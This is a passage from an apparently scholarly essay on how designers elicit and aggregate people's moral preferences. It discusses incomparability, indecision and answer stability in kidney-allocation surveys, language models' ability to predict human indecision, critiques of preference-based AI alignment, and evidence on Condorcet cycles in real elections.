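John Broome explains such cases as vagueness. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs would not settle it. "Has a stronger claim than" may have similar borderline cases. Broome also argues that this leaves no room for incomparability. Imagine a row of patients like A, each of whom would gain slightly more years than the last, with claims running from clearly weaker than B's to clearly stronger. If incomparability exists, there is a middle stretch where it is false that either claim is stronger.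 The stretch presumably has blurred edges. At the upper edge, it is false that B's claim is stronger, but neither true nor false that the other patient's is. Broome holds that when one of two such statements is false and the other is not, the other must be true. That would make the edge sharp, which is hard to believe, so he rejects the middle stretch. Critics have offered several counterexamples to his principle, which weaken the argument according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The vagueness view still requires fewer new assumptions, since nearly everyone already accepts that words can be vague.

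Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues for a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being *on a par*. Her argument also uses a series of cases. The first is a patient like A whose claim is clearly weaker than B's, and each later case is slightly better in one respect, until the last is A. The first patient is comparable with B. Chang thinks that a small change in a single respect cannot make a comparable pair incomparable, so A must be comparable with B too. Since none of the three usual relations holds between A and B, there must be a fourth. The obvious worry is that similar reasoning leads to the false conclusion that losing one hair at a time never makes anyone bald.

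Raz accepts the conclusion at face value and holds that A and B are incomparable.

Designers don't have to settle this dispute, but they should notice when it affects their work. Better questions may produce a complete ranking if Nadia is merely ignorant, but on the other three views they may do so only by pushing her into one.

### What aggregation rules do with a missing comparison

Arrow's conditions and the Borda count take complete rankings as input. In the earlier example, Ines and Tom both rank the kidney policies in the order life-years, longest wait, lottery. Suppose Ruth now says only that the lottery is better than life-years, and cannot place longest wait. Three complete rankings fit what she said. If the authority puts longest wait at the top of her ranking, life-years and longest wait tie at 4 points each under the Borda count. Life-years wins by 4 points to 3 if longest wait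 goes in the middle, and by 5 to 2 if it goes last. The authority's decision about how to complete Ruth's ranking can therefore affect which policy is chosen.

Recording a tie doesn't work either. If Ruth's ranking tied the longest-wait policy with both of the others, those two would have to be tied with each other, and she has said that they are not.

A rule could accept incomplete rankings and treat a missing comparison as no objection. It might put one policy above another whenever somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the other. That looks harmless, but consider three people who can each make only one comparison:

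| | Ranks | Cannot place |
|---|---|---|
| First person | life-years above longest wait | lottery |
| Second person | longest wait above lottery | life-years |
| Third person | lottery above life-years | longest wait |

Nobody objects to any of the three comparisons, so the rule allows all of them, and together they form a cycle. The philosopher Brian Hedden argues more generally that the Pareto principle is sound if it requires an option to be better for someone and *at least as good* for everyone else. Many philosophers write "not worse" instead, which is equivalent only when everyone can rank all the options. The "at least as good" version avoids the cycle but leaves all three policies unranked.

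### An exchange rate that the respondent never endorsed

Most surveys for algorithms do not let people leave a comparison blank. Suppose a survey makes Nadia choose between patients A and B several times, with other questions in between, and she picks each half the time. A designer then fits a Bradley–Terry model in which a patient's score is a weighted sum of the years they would gain and the number of their children. Equal choice rates mean equal scores, so in this model the extra 10 years A would gain count as much as B's two children, and each child counts as much as exactly five years of life.

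With a weight of 0.1 per year and 0.5 per child, both patients score 2.0, and A+ scores 2.1. The model predicts that Nadia will pick A+ over B about 52% of the time. Software that always gives the kidney to the patient with the highest score will pick A+ every time because of one extra year, even though Nadia has denied that A+ has the stronger claim.

The model then applies the same rate to comparisons she was never asked to make. For example, it ranks a patient with four children above one who would gain 19 more years. A single forced choice is less of a problem, because picking B once implies only that a child is worth at least five years, but the model still treats that choice as evidence about a rate she may not have.

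As in the voting system for driverless cars, her hesitation also costs her influence if the designer averages everyone's weights.

### Letting people flip a coin

How often would people decline to choose if they could? McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, recruited American online workers and showed them 15 pairs of hypothetical kidney patients, described by age, number of child dependents and daily drinks before diagnosis. One group of 62 could pick either patient or flip a coin. A second group of 60 had to pick a patient. (The paper's appendix gives the groups as 60 and 59.)

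| | More popular patient | Less popular patient | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin allowed | 581 | 74 | 275 |
| Forced choice | 751 | 149 | – |

People who could flip a coin instead of choosing a patient did so in 30% of their answers. On one question, 35 of the 62 people in this group flipped the coin, and 22 chose the more popular patient. In the group that had to choose, 54 of 60 chose that patient. A designer who saw only the forced answers would have reported 90% agreement on a question that most people in the other group left to chance.

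People who wanted to flip a coin were not always indifferent between the patients. If they had all picked at random when forced to choose, the more popular patient would have received about 77% of the forced votes, but the actual share was 83%. Assuming the groups were otherwise alike, people who would have flipped a coin chose the more popular patient about seven times in ten. McElfresh and colleagues reject the indifference hypothesis at the 1% level, but their test treats each person's 15 answers as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

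The same patient won on all 15 questions in both groups, so forcing people to choose would not have changed the outcome for an authority that takes a majority vote on each case. Forcing a choice matters more for methods that fit weights, because these depend on the margins of victory.

Some of the coin flips clearly don't show that people found the patients incomparable. McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who differ only in that one has three drinks a week and the other four. People who must choose overwhelmingly pick the lighter drinker, but most would rather flip a coin if they can. Nothing favors the heavier drinker, so this is not a conflict of values. Perhaps people think one drink is too trivial a reason to let somebody die. This also matters for step 2 of the small-improvement argument, which needs an improvement that strengthens the patient's claim. An extra year of life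 probably does, but one fewer drink a week may not.

In a second study, McElfresh and colleagues tried to find out why people flip the coin. Each participant saw 40 random pairs of patients. 132 people could flip the coin, and another 132 had to choose a patient. Of those who could flip, 26 never did. For each of the other 106, the researchers fitted several models to half of the person's answers and tested them on the other half. A model in which people flip when the two patients are close in value fitted best for 29 people, and one in which they flip when both patients have strong claims fitted best for 22. A general-purpose neural network, which doesn't show why people flip, fitted best for 30. The model closest to incomparability, in which people flip unless one patient is better in every respect, did not fit best for anyone.

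That is some evidence against the idea that people flip whenever values conflict, but it does little to answer the philosophers' question. Twenty answers are few for fitting even a simple model. Every one of these models also assumes that the person has an underlying number for each patient, so fitting them could not have revealed that the number was missing.

### Indecision in language models

Developers increasingly use language models to predict or stand in for human judgments, so it matters whether the models hesitate over the same choices as people. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave similar kidney questions to nine language models released in 2024 and 2025. Without the option to flip a coin, 17% of people's answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% for the eight models in the comparison. When the researchers added the coin flip,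 the models chose it far less often than people did. Rewording the option as "both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models. Two DeepSeek models chose the younger patient regardless of either patient's health or drinking habits, whereas people chose the older patient if the younger one's combined health and drinking habits were bad enough.

Dickerson and colleagues then trained four smaller models on 3,960 answers from the people in McElfresh and colleagues' second study. When a coin flip was an option, the best of them, Qwen-3-14B, went from predicting 45% of the answers correctly to 66%. The models also began to flip coins, but more than 60% of their flips came where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the flips that people made. A simple decision tree fitted to the same data predicted 64% of answers, so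 part of the problem may be that people's indecision is hard to predict from three facts about each patient. Newer models may do better, but training a model to flip coins more often is not enough to make it flip them on the same questions as people.

### Refusing to compare

Other people don't hesitate, because they think the comparison itself is wrong. Raz gives the example of being offered a large sum of money to leave your spouse for a month. Most people would be indignant. Raz thinks this indignation is part of what it means to value companionship, and that someone prepared to put a price on it is not capable of that kind of relationship. The psychologist Philip Tetlock calls exchanges between something sacred and something ordinary *taboo trade-offs*.

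Raz argues that companionship and money are incomparable. If companionship were simply worth more, he reasons, people who chose the money would be acting against reason. Chang replies that when two things are incomparable, neither ranks above the other, yet people who refuse to sell a friendship clearly rank it above the money. These people may have a complete ranking, perhaps including an extreme price at which they would sell, and object to being asked for it.

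Chang seems right about many refusals, which makes them hard to interpret in a survey. A person who will not say how many dollars a life is worth may have no exchange rate, a very high one, or a moral objection to surveys that ask for one. If the survey requires a number, the designer will get one but will not be able to tell from it which of these is true.

### Choosing without a ranking

Somebody has to get the kidney, but it does not follow that the designers may as well force a choice. The economist Amartya Sen distinguishes two standards for a justified choice. The stricter one requires an option to be at least as good as every other, while the looser one requires only that no other option is better. By the looser standard, Nadia could justifiably choose either A or B. Her choice would not show that A and B have equal claims, though, so a designer who decides this case that way has no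 basis for deriving an exchange rate to use in other cases.

The looser standard can permit a sequence of choices that leads to a worse policy. Suppose an authority replaces a good version of the longest-wait policy with life-years, which is not worse. Later it replaces life-years with a slightly inferior version of longest wait, which is not worse than life-years. Each switch was permissible, but the authority now has a worse policy than it started with. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Broome's answer is that whoever chose life-years over the good version of longest wait has already decided against the inferior one, and should stick to that unless they disown the earlier decision. Software can do this only if it keeps a record of what it rejected.

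Chang thinks that when options are on a par, a person can commit to one and so create a reason to stay with it. This is an attractive account of how someone chooses a career, but if Nadia has made no commitment and the software picks for her, its designers have made the commitment in her place.

### Using a range of weights

A more technical reply is to give Nadia a set of utility functions instead of one. The designer records that she prefers one patient to another only if every function in the set agrees. Suppose she can say only that a child counts for between 3 and 8 years of life. B's two children are then worth between 6 and 16 years. A would gain 10 more years than B, and A+ would gain 11 more. Both differences fall inside the range, so neither A nor A+ ranks above or below B. A+ ranks above A under every function, since the two differ only in years. The set therefore reproduces every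 step of the small-improvement argument without contradiction.

An incomplete ranking can also be aggregated with other rankings, and the result may settle a case that the incomplete ranking leaves open. Suppose Nadia counts a child as somewhere between 3 and 8 years of life, Tom counts a child as one year, and the authority averages their rates, treating a year of life as the same unit for both. The average lies between 2 and 4.5 years per child, so two children are worth at most 9 years, and A gets the kidney wherever Nadia's rate lies in her range. If Tom counts a child as five years instead, the average lies between 4 and 6.5, two children are worth between 8 and 13 years, and the case remains open.

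Giving each *patient* an interval of values, say 15 to 25 for A and 16 to 26 for A+, would not show that A+ has the stronger claim, because the intervals overlap. Chang also argues, in *Parity, interval value, and choice*, that intervals are incompatible with parity. Rabinowicz notes that lists of numbers might still represent options that are on a par.

This is probably the best repair for designers who want to keep using weights. They have to ask more questions to find both ends of Nadia's range, and those ends may be as vague as everything else. They also still need a way to choose when the case stays open.

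### Asking for the reasons behind preferences

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, collect people's values rather than their preferences. They follow the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely instrumental. If you are looking for a restaurant to catch up with an old friend, "open tonight" is an instrumental criterion, while "quiet enough for an intimate talk" is closer to what you care about.

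One method uses a chatbot to interview people about what a language model should attend to when it answers a particular request. The chatbot condenses each person's answer into a *values card*. Participants then see pairs of cards and say which is wiser for that situation. Their judgments form a *moral graph*, which links each card to the ones that people judged wiser in the same context.

Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive requests, one of them from a Christian girl considering an abortion. Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if others had not judged their value the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often rose to the top without anyone naming those people as experts.

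These figures are high for such a topic, but they measure approval of the process. Approval doesn't show that people could rank values they couldn't rank before. "Wiser than" is another pairwise comparison, so someone may find two cards just as hard to order, and a group's votes can in principle form a cycle.

The method may have succeeded partly because of the kind of decision involved. One card from the study is about whether the model can encourage the girl to make her own choice without imposing an agenda. Another is about whether it can help her find people in her life with more experience. A single reply can do both, so participants who disagree about abortion can each see their value reflected in it. By contrast, when two patients need the same kidney, only one can receive it. Klingefjord and colleagues say their approach is not best suited to situations that are fundamentally win-lose.

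### The case against preferences as the target

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, think the trouble goes deeper than missing comparisons. They identify four assumptions behind most work on aligning AI with human values:

- People's behaviour approximately maximises the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility function can represent.
- Rational agents maximise expected utility, and AI systems should too.
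- A system aligned with one person satisfies that person's preferences.
- A system aligned with many people satisfies their combined preferences.

Against the first, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, sometimes on the spot, and that a single number leaves the reasons out. The usual statistical model of a choice between two options is the Bradley–Terry formula, in which β sets how closely choices follow expected utility *U*. The formula can represent Nadia's hesitation only as indifference (a near-tie in *U*) or error (a low β). Choices alone don't even determine the direction of *U*. They cite a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that data cannot distinguish a person who pursues their preferences from one who has the opposite preferences and acts against them. In the formula, reversing the signs of both β and *U* leaves every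 probability unchanged.

Against the second, they argue that a rational agent need not have complete preferences, and that expected utility theory does not specify which preferences are acceptable. The third fails when a person's preferences change or differ between contexts. As for the fourth, a sum of preferences may not reflect people's welfare or what they could accept, and it treats different kinds of judgment as the same. For example, an annotator who marks a response as less harmful may not prefer it overall.

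Their alternative is to align each system with standards suited to its social role, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. They present the paper as a broad research agenda whose brief arguments are not meant to be decisive.

The criticisms of a single utility function seem to me stronger than the alternative. The role of a kidney allocator rules out actions such as taking bribes or ignoring medical need, but it does not settle whether two children outweigh ten years of life. The people affected would have to negotiate that. Some would be as torn as Nadia, and if they failed to agree, they would need a rule for deciding.

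Some later work keeps preferences but gives up the single number. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies*, for example, uses several value systems. Dickerson and colleagues suggest training models to match the whole distribution of people's answers, including their indecision, instead of the most popular answer. This would represent public opinion more accurately, but they do not discuss what it would mean for allocating kidneys. If 80% of people would choose patient A and 20% would choose patient B, a system that matched those proportions would give B the kidney one time in five, which is random dictatorship with a new draw for each pair of patients.

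## Repeated surveys that test whether moral preferences are stable

When 60% of survey respondents give a kidney to patient A and 40% give it to patient B, they may hold settled, opposing views, or many of them may have given answers they would change on another day. A single round of questions isn't enough to distinguish these cases, whether the respondents are survey participants or RLHF annotators, but asking the same people the same questions again can help.

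Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe two kinds of unstable answer in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. *Non-attitudes* are answers that people give to be cooperative, or to avoid looking ignorant, when they have no opinion. Philip Converse found in 1964 that many people's answers on several political issues varied almost at random between surveys months apart. *Constructed preferences* are answers that people work out on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. They reveal something about what a person cares about, but they may change on another day if other considerations come to mind.

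### Retesting judgments about sacrificial dilemmas

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people, nearly all British, six dilemmas in which killing one person would save five. Participants rated each killing on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it". About a week later they rated the same dilemmas again, with the characters' names changed to make the dilemmas harder to recognise.

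The correlation between the two sets of ratings averaged 0.66, where 1 would mean that the first ratings predicted the second perfectly. On a typical dilemma, 49% of people changed their rating and 14% crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse. Just over half of the participants crossed the midpoint on at least one dilemma. Other questionnaires about morality have produced retest correlations between 0.44 and 0.82, so these ratings don't seem unusually unstable, even though trolley problems are artificial.

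People may also change their answers because they have thought of better ones. To test this, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked a third time, reasoning that a change made for good reasons should last. But people who had crossed the midpoint on a dilemma between the first two rounds had about five times the odds of crossing it again. Only 16% of participants said thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their mind on any of them, and these people accounted for about a fifth of the reversals. This is fairly good evidence that most changes were not reasoned, although people often don't know why they changed their minds.

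### Kidney choices over ten sessions

Designers of algorithms usually ask people to choose between two options, so Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, repeatedly asked people to choose between two kidney patients. They recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another, and invited them to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients. Six of these pairs, three designed to be easy and three to be controversial, appeared in every session, with the order of the patients and their features shuffled. Many participants dropped out, so the results come from the 19 and 52 people who answered at least half of the questions.

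A person's *response stability* on a repeated pair is the share of their answers that match their more frequent choice. Someone who picks patient A in eight sessions out of ten is 80% stable, and the lowest possible score is 50%. These percentages can seem more reassuring than they should, since two of that person's ten answers picked at random would differ 36% of the time.

The second study gave these results:

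| Repeated pair | Answers for the more popular patient | Average response stability |
|---|---|---|
| Three easy pairs | 99.2–99.7% | 99.0–99.6% |
| First controversial pair | 63.2% | 85.8% |
| Second controversial pair | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Third controversial pair | 71.9% | 87.9% |

Instability, the share of answers that depart from a person's usual choice, was therefore 1% or less on the easy pairs and 12% to 14% on the controversial ones. In the first study, only one pair truly divided people, with instability of about 10%. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10% to 18% for controversial cases, somewhat wider than these averages.

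Carelessness does not seem to explain the changes. On the pair that divided people most evenly, answers that departed from a person's usual choice took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for other answers. When a pop-up window asked participants to confirm their choice, they changed it on less than 2% of the repeated pairs. The number of differences between the patients does not explain much either, because the patients differed in five features in one of the easy pairs as well as in all three controversial pairs.

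The best predictor of a changed answer was how close the two patients' scores were when Boerstler and colleagues calculated them using the participant's own fitted weights. This is a problem for designers because they learn the most from close cases about how a person trades one feature against another. Some participants may have been indifferent between the two patients, in which case picking different ones on different days would be consistent with a stable view.

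Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, two models of the same person made the same prediction for 79.6% of pairs, compared with 73.4% for models of two different people. This small gap may understate how much more people agree with themselves than with strangers, because the models used to compare different people were fitted to all of each person's sessions, while those used to compare a person's own sessions were fitted to only one each. Simulated respondents who followed a fixed rule perfectly reached only 88.6% agreement between sessions, so more than half of the disagreement within a person may come from fitting models to so few answers.

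### A larger study of kidney choices

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar study with up to five sessions, about two days apart on average. They recruited 1,410 people, of whom 1,227 passed the attention checks. The analysis covers the 404 who completed at least three valid sessions, and only 132 completed all five.

Each session again had 60 pairs, this time with eight features per patient, and six pairs appeared twice in every session. In two of the six, one feature favoured one patient and seven favoured the other. In another two, two features favoured each patient and four were equal. In the last two, four features favoured each patient. Average instability ranged from 6% to 20%, and people were most stable on the two pairs with a seven-to-one split. They were less stable when their own fitted weights gave the patients similar scores and when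 they used more features.

Because so many participants dropped out, these figures are hard to apply to the public. People who return for a third 22-minute session are probably more careful than those who leave, so the general population may change its answers more often. The participants were also laypeople making hypothetical choices, and a few days is a short time for moral views to change.

Response stability covers only the six repeated pairs. To use the other answers as well, Keswani and colleagues fitted a model to each session and had the models predict choices on 10,000 random pairs. They defined *model stability* as

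(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two models agree on 85% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is 0.7. Model stability fell slightly as the time between sessions grew.

A person can give the same answers to the six pairs while relying on different features from before, so the two measures can diverge. Keswani and colleagues split the participants at the median of each measure, which produced four groups:

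| Answers | Model | People | Change over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied more and more on their most important feature |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Did the same, but started with more features |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept using many features, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Changed the importance of features considerably |

The same pattern can have more than one cause. People who came to rely on one feature may have been tired, or may have worked out what mattered to them. People who kept using many features may have had unformed views, or may have thought a decision about a kidney deserved attention to every detail. The last group answered faster than the third, which suggests less deliberation. But a model fitted to erratic answers will also be erratic, so some of these people's weights may only appear to have changed.

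Keswani and colleagues then tested how well AI models predicted answers left out of the training data. The error rate was 5 to 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. The gap was largest for neural networks trained on one person's answers at a time with the Bradley–Terry formula. It was smallest for a small language model trained on everyone's pooled answers, but that model made more errors for every group.

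In three of four tests, errors for the doubly unstable group grew with the number of questions since training. This suggests that people's values changed, because random wavering alone would keep the error rate roughly constant. A higher error rate by itself doesn't show change, since random answers are also hard to predict.

There is less evidence on the comparisons used in RLHF. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of AI responses after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time. The researchers left out judgments of "slightly better" when they tested models because those judgments were so inconsistent. Ten people are too few for a firm estimate, and the questions were not moral ones.

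### Effects of wording and role

In the kidney studies, the question stayed the same and only its layout changed. Answers can shift much more when the question itself changes.

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys about cars that sacrifice their passengers to save more lives. In the first, 76% of participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, people imagined riding with a family member and rated, on a scale up to 100, how likely they were to buy a car. The median was 19 for a car that would sacrifice them and 50 for one that would protect them. Participants also tended to oppose a law requiring self-sacrifice. The median likelihood of buying a car was 21 if the government regulated its choices this way, and 59 if it did not.

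These answers are consistent, since a person can believe that self-sacrifice is morally better, want to protect their child, and object to compulsion. But a designer would build a different car depending on which of the three questions respondents answered.

People's answers also depend on the role they imagine themselves in. In *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019) told people to imagine being the passenger, the pedestrian or an observer, and asked whether a car should kill its one passenger or one pedestrian. Of those in the passenger's role, 32.4% chose to kill the pedestrian, compared with 22.8% of those in the pedestrian's role. Time pressure made a larger difference. Of those who had five seconds to answer, 21.5% chose to kill the pedestrian, compared with 36.5% of those who had thirty.

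The result on time pressure is less certain than it looks. Frank and colleagues excluded about a quarter of the sample for answering too slowly in the first condition or too quickly in the second. The two groups may therefore have contained different kinds of people, in addition to having different time limits.

The role a survey assigns to respondents doesn't always change which option the majority chooses. In Frank and colleagues' study, most people in both roles chose to sacrifice the passenger. In *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, a majority in both roles would sacrifice the passenger to save two or more pedestrians. A majority vote would therefore have the same result for either role, but weights fitted to the responses would differ.

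Small changes in wording can also shift moral judgments. According to *Moral judgment reloaded*, people are more inclined to do nothing when a dilemma uses the word "kill", and more inclined to act when it emphasises "save". These effects are usually modest. *Blame framing and prior knowledge influence moral judgments* cites a meta-analysis in which positive or negative wording shifted moral judgments by an average of 0.22 standard deviations. If opinions follow a normal curve, a shift of that size turns an even split into 59% against 41%, which is enough to decide a close vote. Consulting experts may not avoid the problem, since Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite studies in which several morally irrelevant factors influenced professional philosophers too.

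### Whether errors cancel in large samples

Unstable individual answers may not matter to designers who combine thousands of them, because random errors tend to cancel. If 55% of people really prefer patient A, and everyone has a 14% chance of giving the wrong answer, A receives 53.6% of the answers. A's lead shrinks from 10 points to about 7, but with 10,000 respondents A is still almost certain to win.

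Now suppose that A's supporters, who are 55% of respondents, give the wrong answer 25% of the time and B's supporters only 5% of the time. The overall error rate is similar, at 16%, but A now gets 43.5% and loses. A larger sample would only make the wrong result look more certain. A survey can reliably identify the majority's choice only if errors are independent between people and about equally likely in both directions.

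Boerstler and colleagues raise the averaging argument when discussing their closest pair, where patient A received 52.9% of the answers. They think people's unstable answers make it hard to be certain of A's lead. The small sample seems a bigger problem. With 52 people, the standard error is already about five percentage points, and recruiting more people would reduce it. But if the survey's wording moved 5% of people from A to B, B would win however many people took part.

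Some evidence suggests that real errors are not balanced. Ghafouri and colleagues examined two sets of ratings of AI prompts and responses, and found that inconsistency pushed ratings in particular directions. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Balanced errors should have affected the means much less. However, inconsistent annotators may also hold different values from consistent ones, in which case removing them would exclude some of that group's views as well as reduce noise.

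The moral judgments of a whole sample can also shift in the same direction. In *Daytime REM sleep affects emotional experience but not decision choices*, participants rated sacrificing one person to save others as less acceptable overall in a second session than in the first. Averaging the ratings from one session would not remove a change that most participants share.

Randomising the questions helps with some of these biases. If half the respondents see patient A on the left and half on the right, any preference for the left-hand side cancels out. Wording is harder to randomise because nobody knows what mixture of "kill" and "save" would be neutral. For roles, the designer has to decide how much weight to give the passenger's perspective against the pedestrian's, which is part of the moral question the survey was supposed to answer.

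Averaging people's answers is also wrong when they have learned something between surveys. Suppose 40% of people favour the longest-wait policy, then hear accurate evidence about what happens to older patients while they wait, and 60% favour it afterwards. The average of 50% does not describe what the group thought at either time. Treating the change as noise would give the uninformed answers as much influence as the informed ones.

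### Which of a person's answers should count

Suppose two people each compare the same patients in five sessions. Nadia, who was torn between A and B earlier, answers B, B, B, A, A. Omar answers B, A, B, B, A. A designer who uses each person's first or most frequent answer will record B for both, and one who uses the latest answer will record A for both.

Five answers can't establish that Nadia has a new view, even though she seems to have changed her mind while Omar seems to waver. Someone who picks B at random 60% of the time is exactly as likely to produce her sequence as his. Even a much longer record would not show why she had changed.

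Keswani and colleagues argue that when a person's answers change, the right one to use depends on why they changed. The latest answer is best if the person has been learning what they value, but not if they have become tired. Using the most frequent answer makes sense if the others are mistakes, but is unfair to someone who has reconsidered. Some existing training methods give recent choices more weight, and others tolerate noisy choices. To choose between them, a designer needs to know why the answers changed and to rule out deliberate manipulation.

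Asking people for their reasons would help, though their reports aren't wholly reliable. Some of Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's participants said they had changed their minds about a dilemma even though their ratings had not changed. In the larger kidney study, participants with the most stable answers tended to say they relied on more features than their choices suggested. So a person's stable answer can still differ from the principle they would endorse.

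Designers could also show people their conflicting answers and ask which one they stand by. This lets the person, rather than the designer, judge first which change was a mistake. It takes little effort for the few cases where answers conflict, and easy cases like those in Boerstler and colleagues' second study probably don't need it. But the reply is itself only one answer from one day, and someone who finds the two patients incomparable may stand by neither answer. For that person, recording a range of acceptable weights would be more accurate than choosing among the answers.

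## How often cycles and manipulation appear in recorded votes and feedback

Voting theorems prove that majorities can form a cycle and that voters can gain by lying about their preferences. In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), the political scientist William Riker argued that both problems are common enough to make the popular will meaningless. If he was right, the results of an algorithm built from public votes would be meaningless in the same way. But real preferences may be orderly enough that these problems are rare, and researchers now have a fair amount of data to check.

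### Riker's cases and Mackie's replies

Dowding (2006), in *Can Populism Be Defended?*, separates two arguments in Riker's book. One is that different rules can pick different winners from the same rankings, and nobody has an independent measure of the true winner. The other is that we cannot tell from the result whether anyone voted strategically or arranged the agenda. Riker concluded that elections are useful for removing bad officials but do not reveal what the public wants.

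Riker supported this with episodes from political history. In 1956, the US House of Representatives considered a bill to fund new schools. Representative Adam Clayton Powell proposed an amendment denying the money to segregated schools. The House passed the amendment and then rejected the amended bill. Riker argued that the original bill would have passed, and that some opponents of school aid had voted for the amendment to sink the bill. On his account, the majorities formed a cycle in which the amended bill beat the original, the original beat no bill, and no bill beat the amended bill. But the House never voted between the original bill and no bill, so the second step depends on Riker's reading of what members wanted.

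In *Democracy Defended* (2003), Mackie reexamined this case and many others, including Abraham Lincoln's election in 1860 and the Wilmot Proviso, an 1846 proposal to ban slavery in territory won from Mexico. He concluded that every one of Riker's examples is mistaken and that "almost every developed and published example of a political cycle has now been refuted". He thinks professional politicians are too canny to fall for such tricks, and he titled his chapter on the Powell amendment "Assuming irrational actors".

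Dowding considers this the finest part of the book, but he points to a case that Mackie set aside as distasteful. In 1978, Charles Plott and Michael Levine described how they had manipulated a flying club's decision about which plane to buy by controlling the agenda. Dowding thinks this is a clear example of successful manipulation, and that it worked because the organisers knew things the members did not. Developers who collect feedback on a language model are in a similar position because they choose which responses to compare and can see everyone's answers, while an annotator sees one pair at a time.

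Mackie's work seriously weakens the claim that manipulation is everywhere. It weakens Riker's first argument less, because different voting rules can produce different winners even when there is no cycle and everybody votes honestly.

### Why there are so few complete rankings

Most elections record only each voter's first choice, which is not enough to find a cycle, so researchers have to reconstruct the rest of each voter's ranking. In *Approval Voting, Borda Winners, and Condorcet Winners* (1998), Michel Regenwetter and Bernard Grofman studied seven elections in which voters could approve of any number of candidates, and worked out which rankings could have produced those ballots. Six data sets gave a transitive majority ranking, and one allowed cycles.

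Pollsters sometimes ask voters to compare every pair of candidates. Kurrild-Klitgaard (2001), in *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting*, found a real cycle in a poll about whom Danish voters wanted as prime minister, when nobody had yet documented one in a large electorate. But such data were scarce, and between 1955 and 2010 researchers published only 47 empirical studies of such cycles, covering 265 elections. van Deemen (2014), in *On the empirical relevance of Condorcet's paradox*, reviewed the evidence and called the matter "still unsettled".

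### Cycles in elections and polls

More places now use ranked ballots. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, looked for a *Condorcet winner*, an alternative that beats each of the others in a majority vote, in four collections:

| Source of the ballots | Contests | No Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| United States, ranked-choice elections | 538 | 2 |
| Scotland, local council elections | 1,070 | 14 |
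| Australia, state and mayoral elections | 328 | 0 |
| A public website for online polls | 22,309 | 5,884 |

Fewer than 1% of the political elections lacked a Condorcet winner, compared with 26% of the online polls. Some of these contests may have had ties rather than cycles, and ties are more likely in small polls. The online polls with a Condorcet winner averaged only 33 ballots, for nine options. According to Electowiki's *Condorcet winner criterion*, Andrew Myers, who runs the polling site, found a Condorcet winner in 83% of non-political polls with at least 10 votes and 98.8% of those with at least 300. A designer who consults a panel of 30 people is therefore more likely to find no Condorcet winner than one who consults thousands.

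Both American exceptions were real cycles. In a 2022 school board election in Oakland, California, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. If 24 of the voters who ranked Manigo above Hutchinson had reversed that order, Hutchinson would have beaten both rivals. The other cycle was in a 2021 Minneapolis council election, where the narrowest of the three margins was 15 votes.

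The choice of rule can matter even without a cycle. In Alaska's August 2022 special congressional election, a majority preferred Nick Begich to each of his two opponents, but instant runoff eliminated him first because he had the fewest first-choice votes.

Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, used post-election surveys to cover more countries. About 424,000 people, surveyed after 253 national elections in 59 countries, rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale from dislike to like. Barbaro and Kurella turned each person's ratings into a ranking, counting equal ratings as ties. A cycle prevented a Condorcet winner in one election, the 2011 presidential election in Peru. The cycle disappeared when they weighted the respondents to match how the electorate had voted.

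A cycle can also occur among the options that a Condorcet winner beats. To include these cycles, Barbaro and Kurella examined every set of three parties or candidates in each election and found cycles in five of the 8,099 sets, or 0.06%.

With survey results like these, a designer is more likely to pick the wrong winner because of sampling error than to find a cycle that leaves no winner. In the German sample for 2013, 799 people rated the Christian Democrats above the Social Democrats and 772 did the opposite. When Barbaro and Kurella repeatedly drew new samples from the same respondents, the Social Democrats became the Condorcet winner about a quarter of the time, but no cycle appeared. Regenwetter, Adams and Grofman (2002) also warn that the majority preference in a sample can differ from the one in the population.

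### Why elections produce so few cycles

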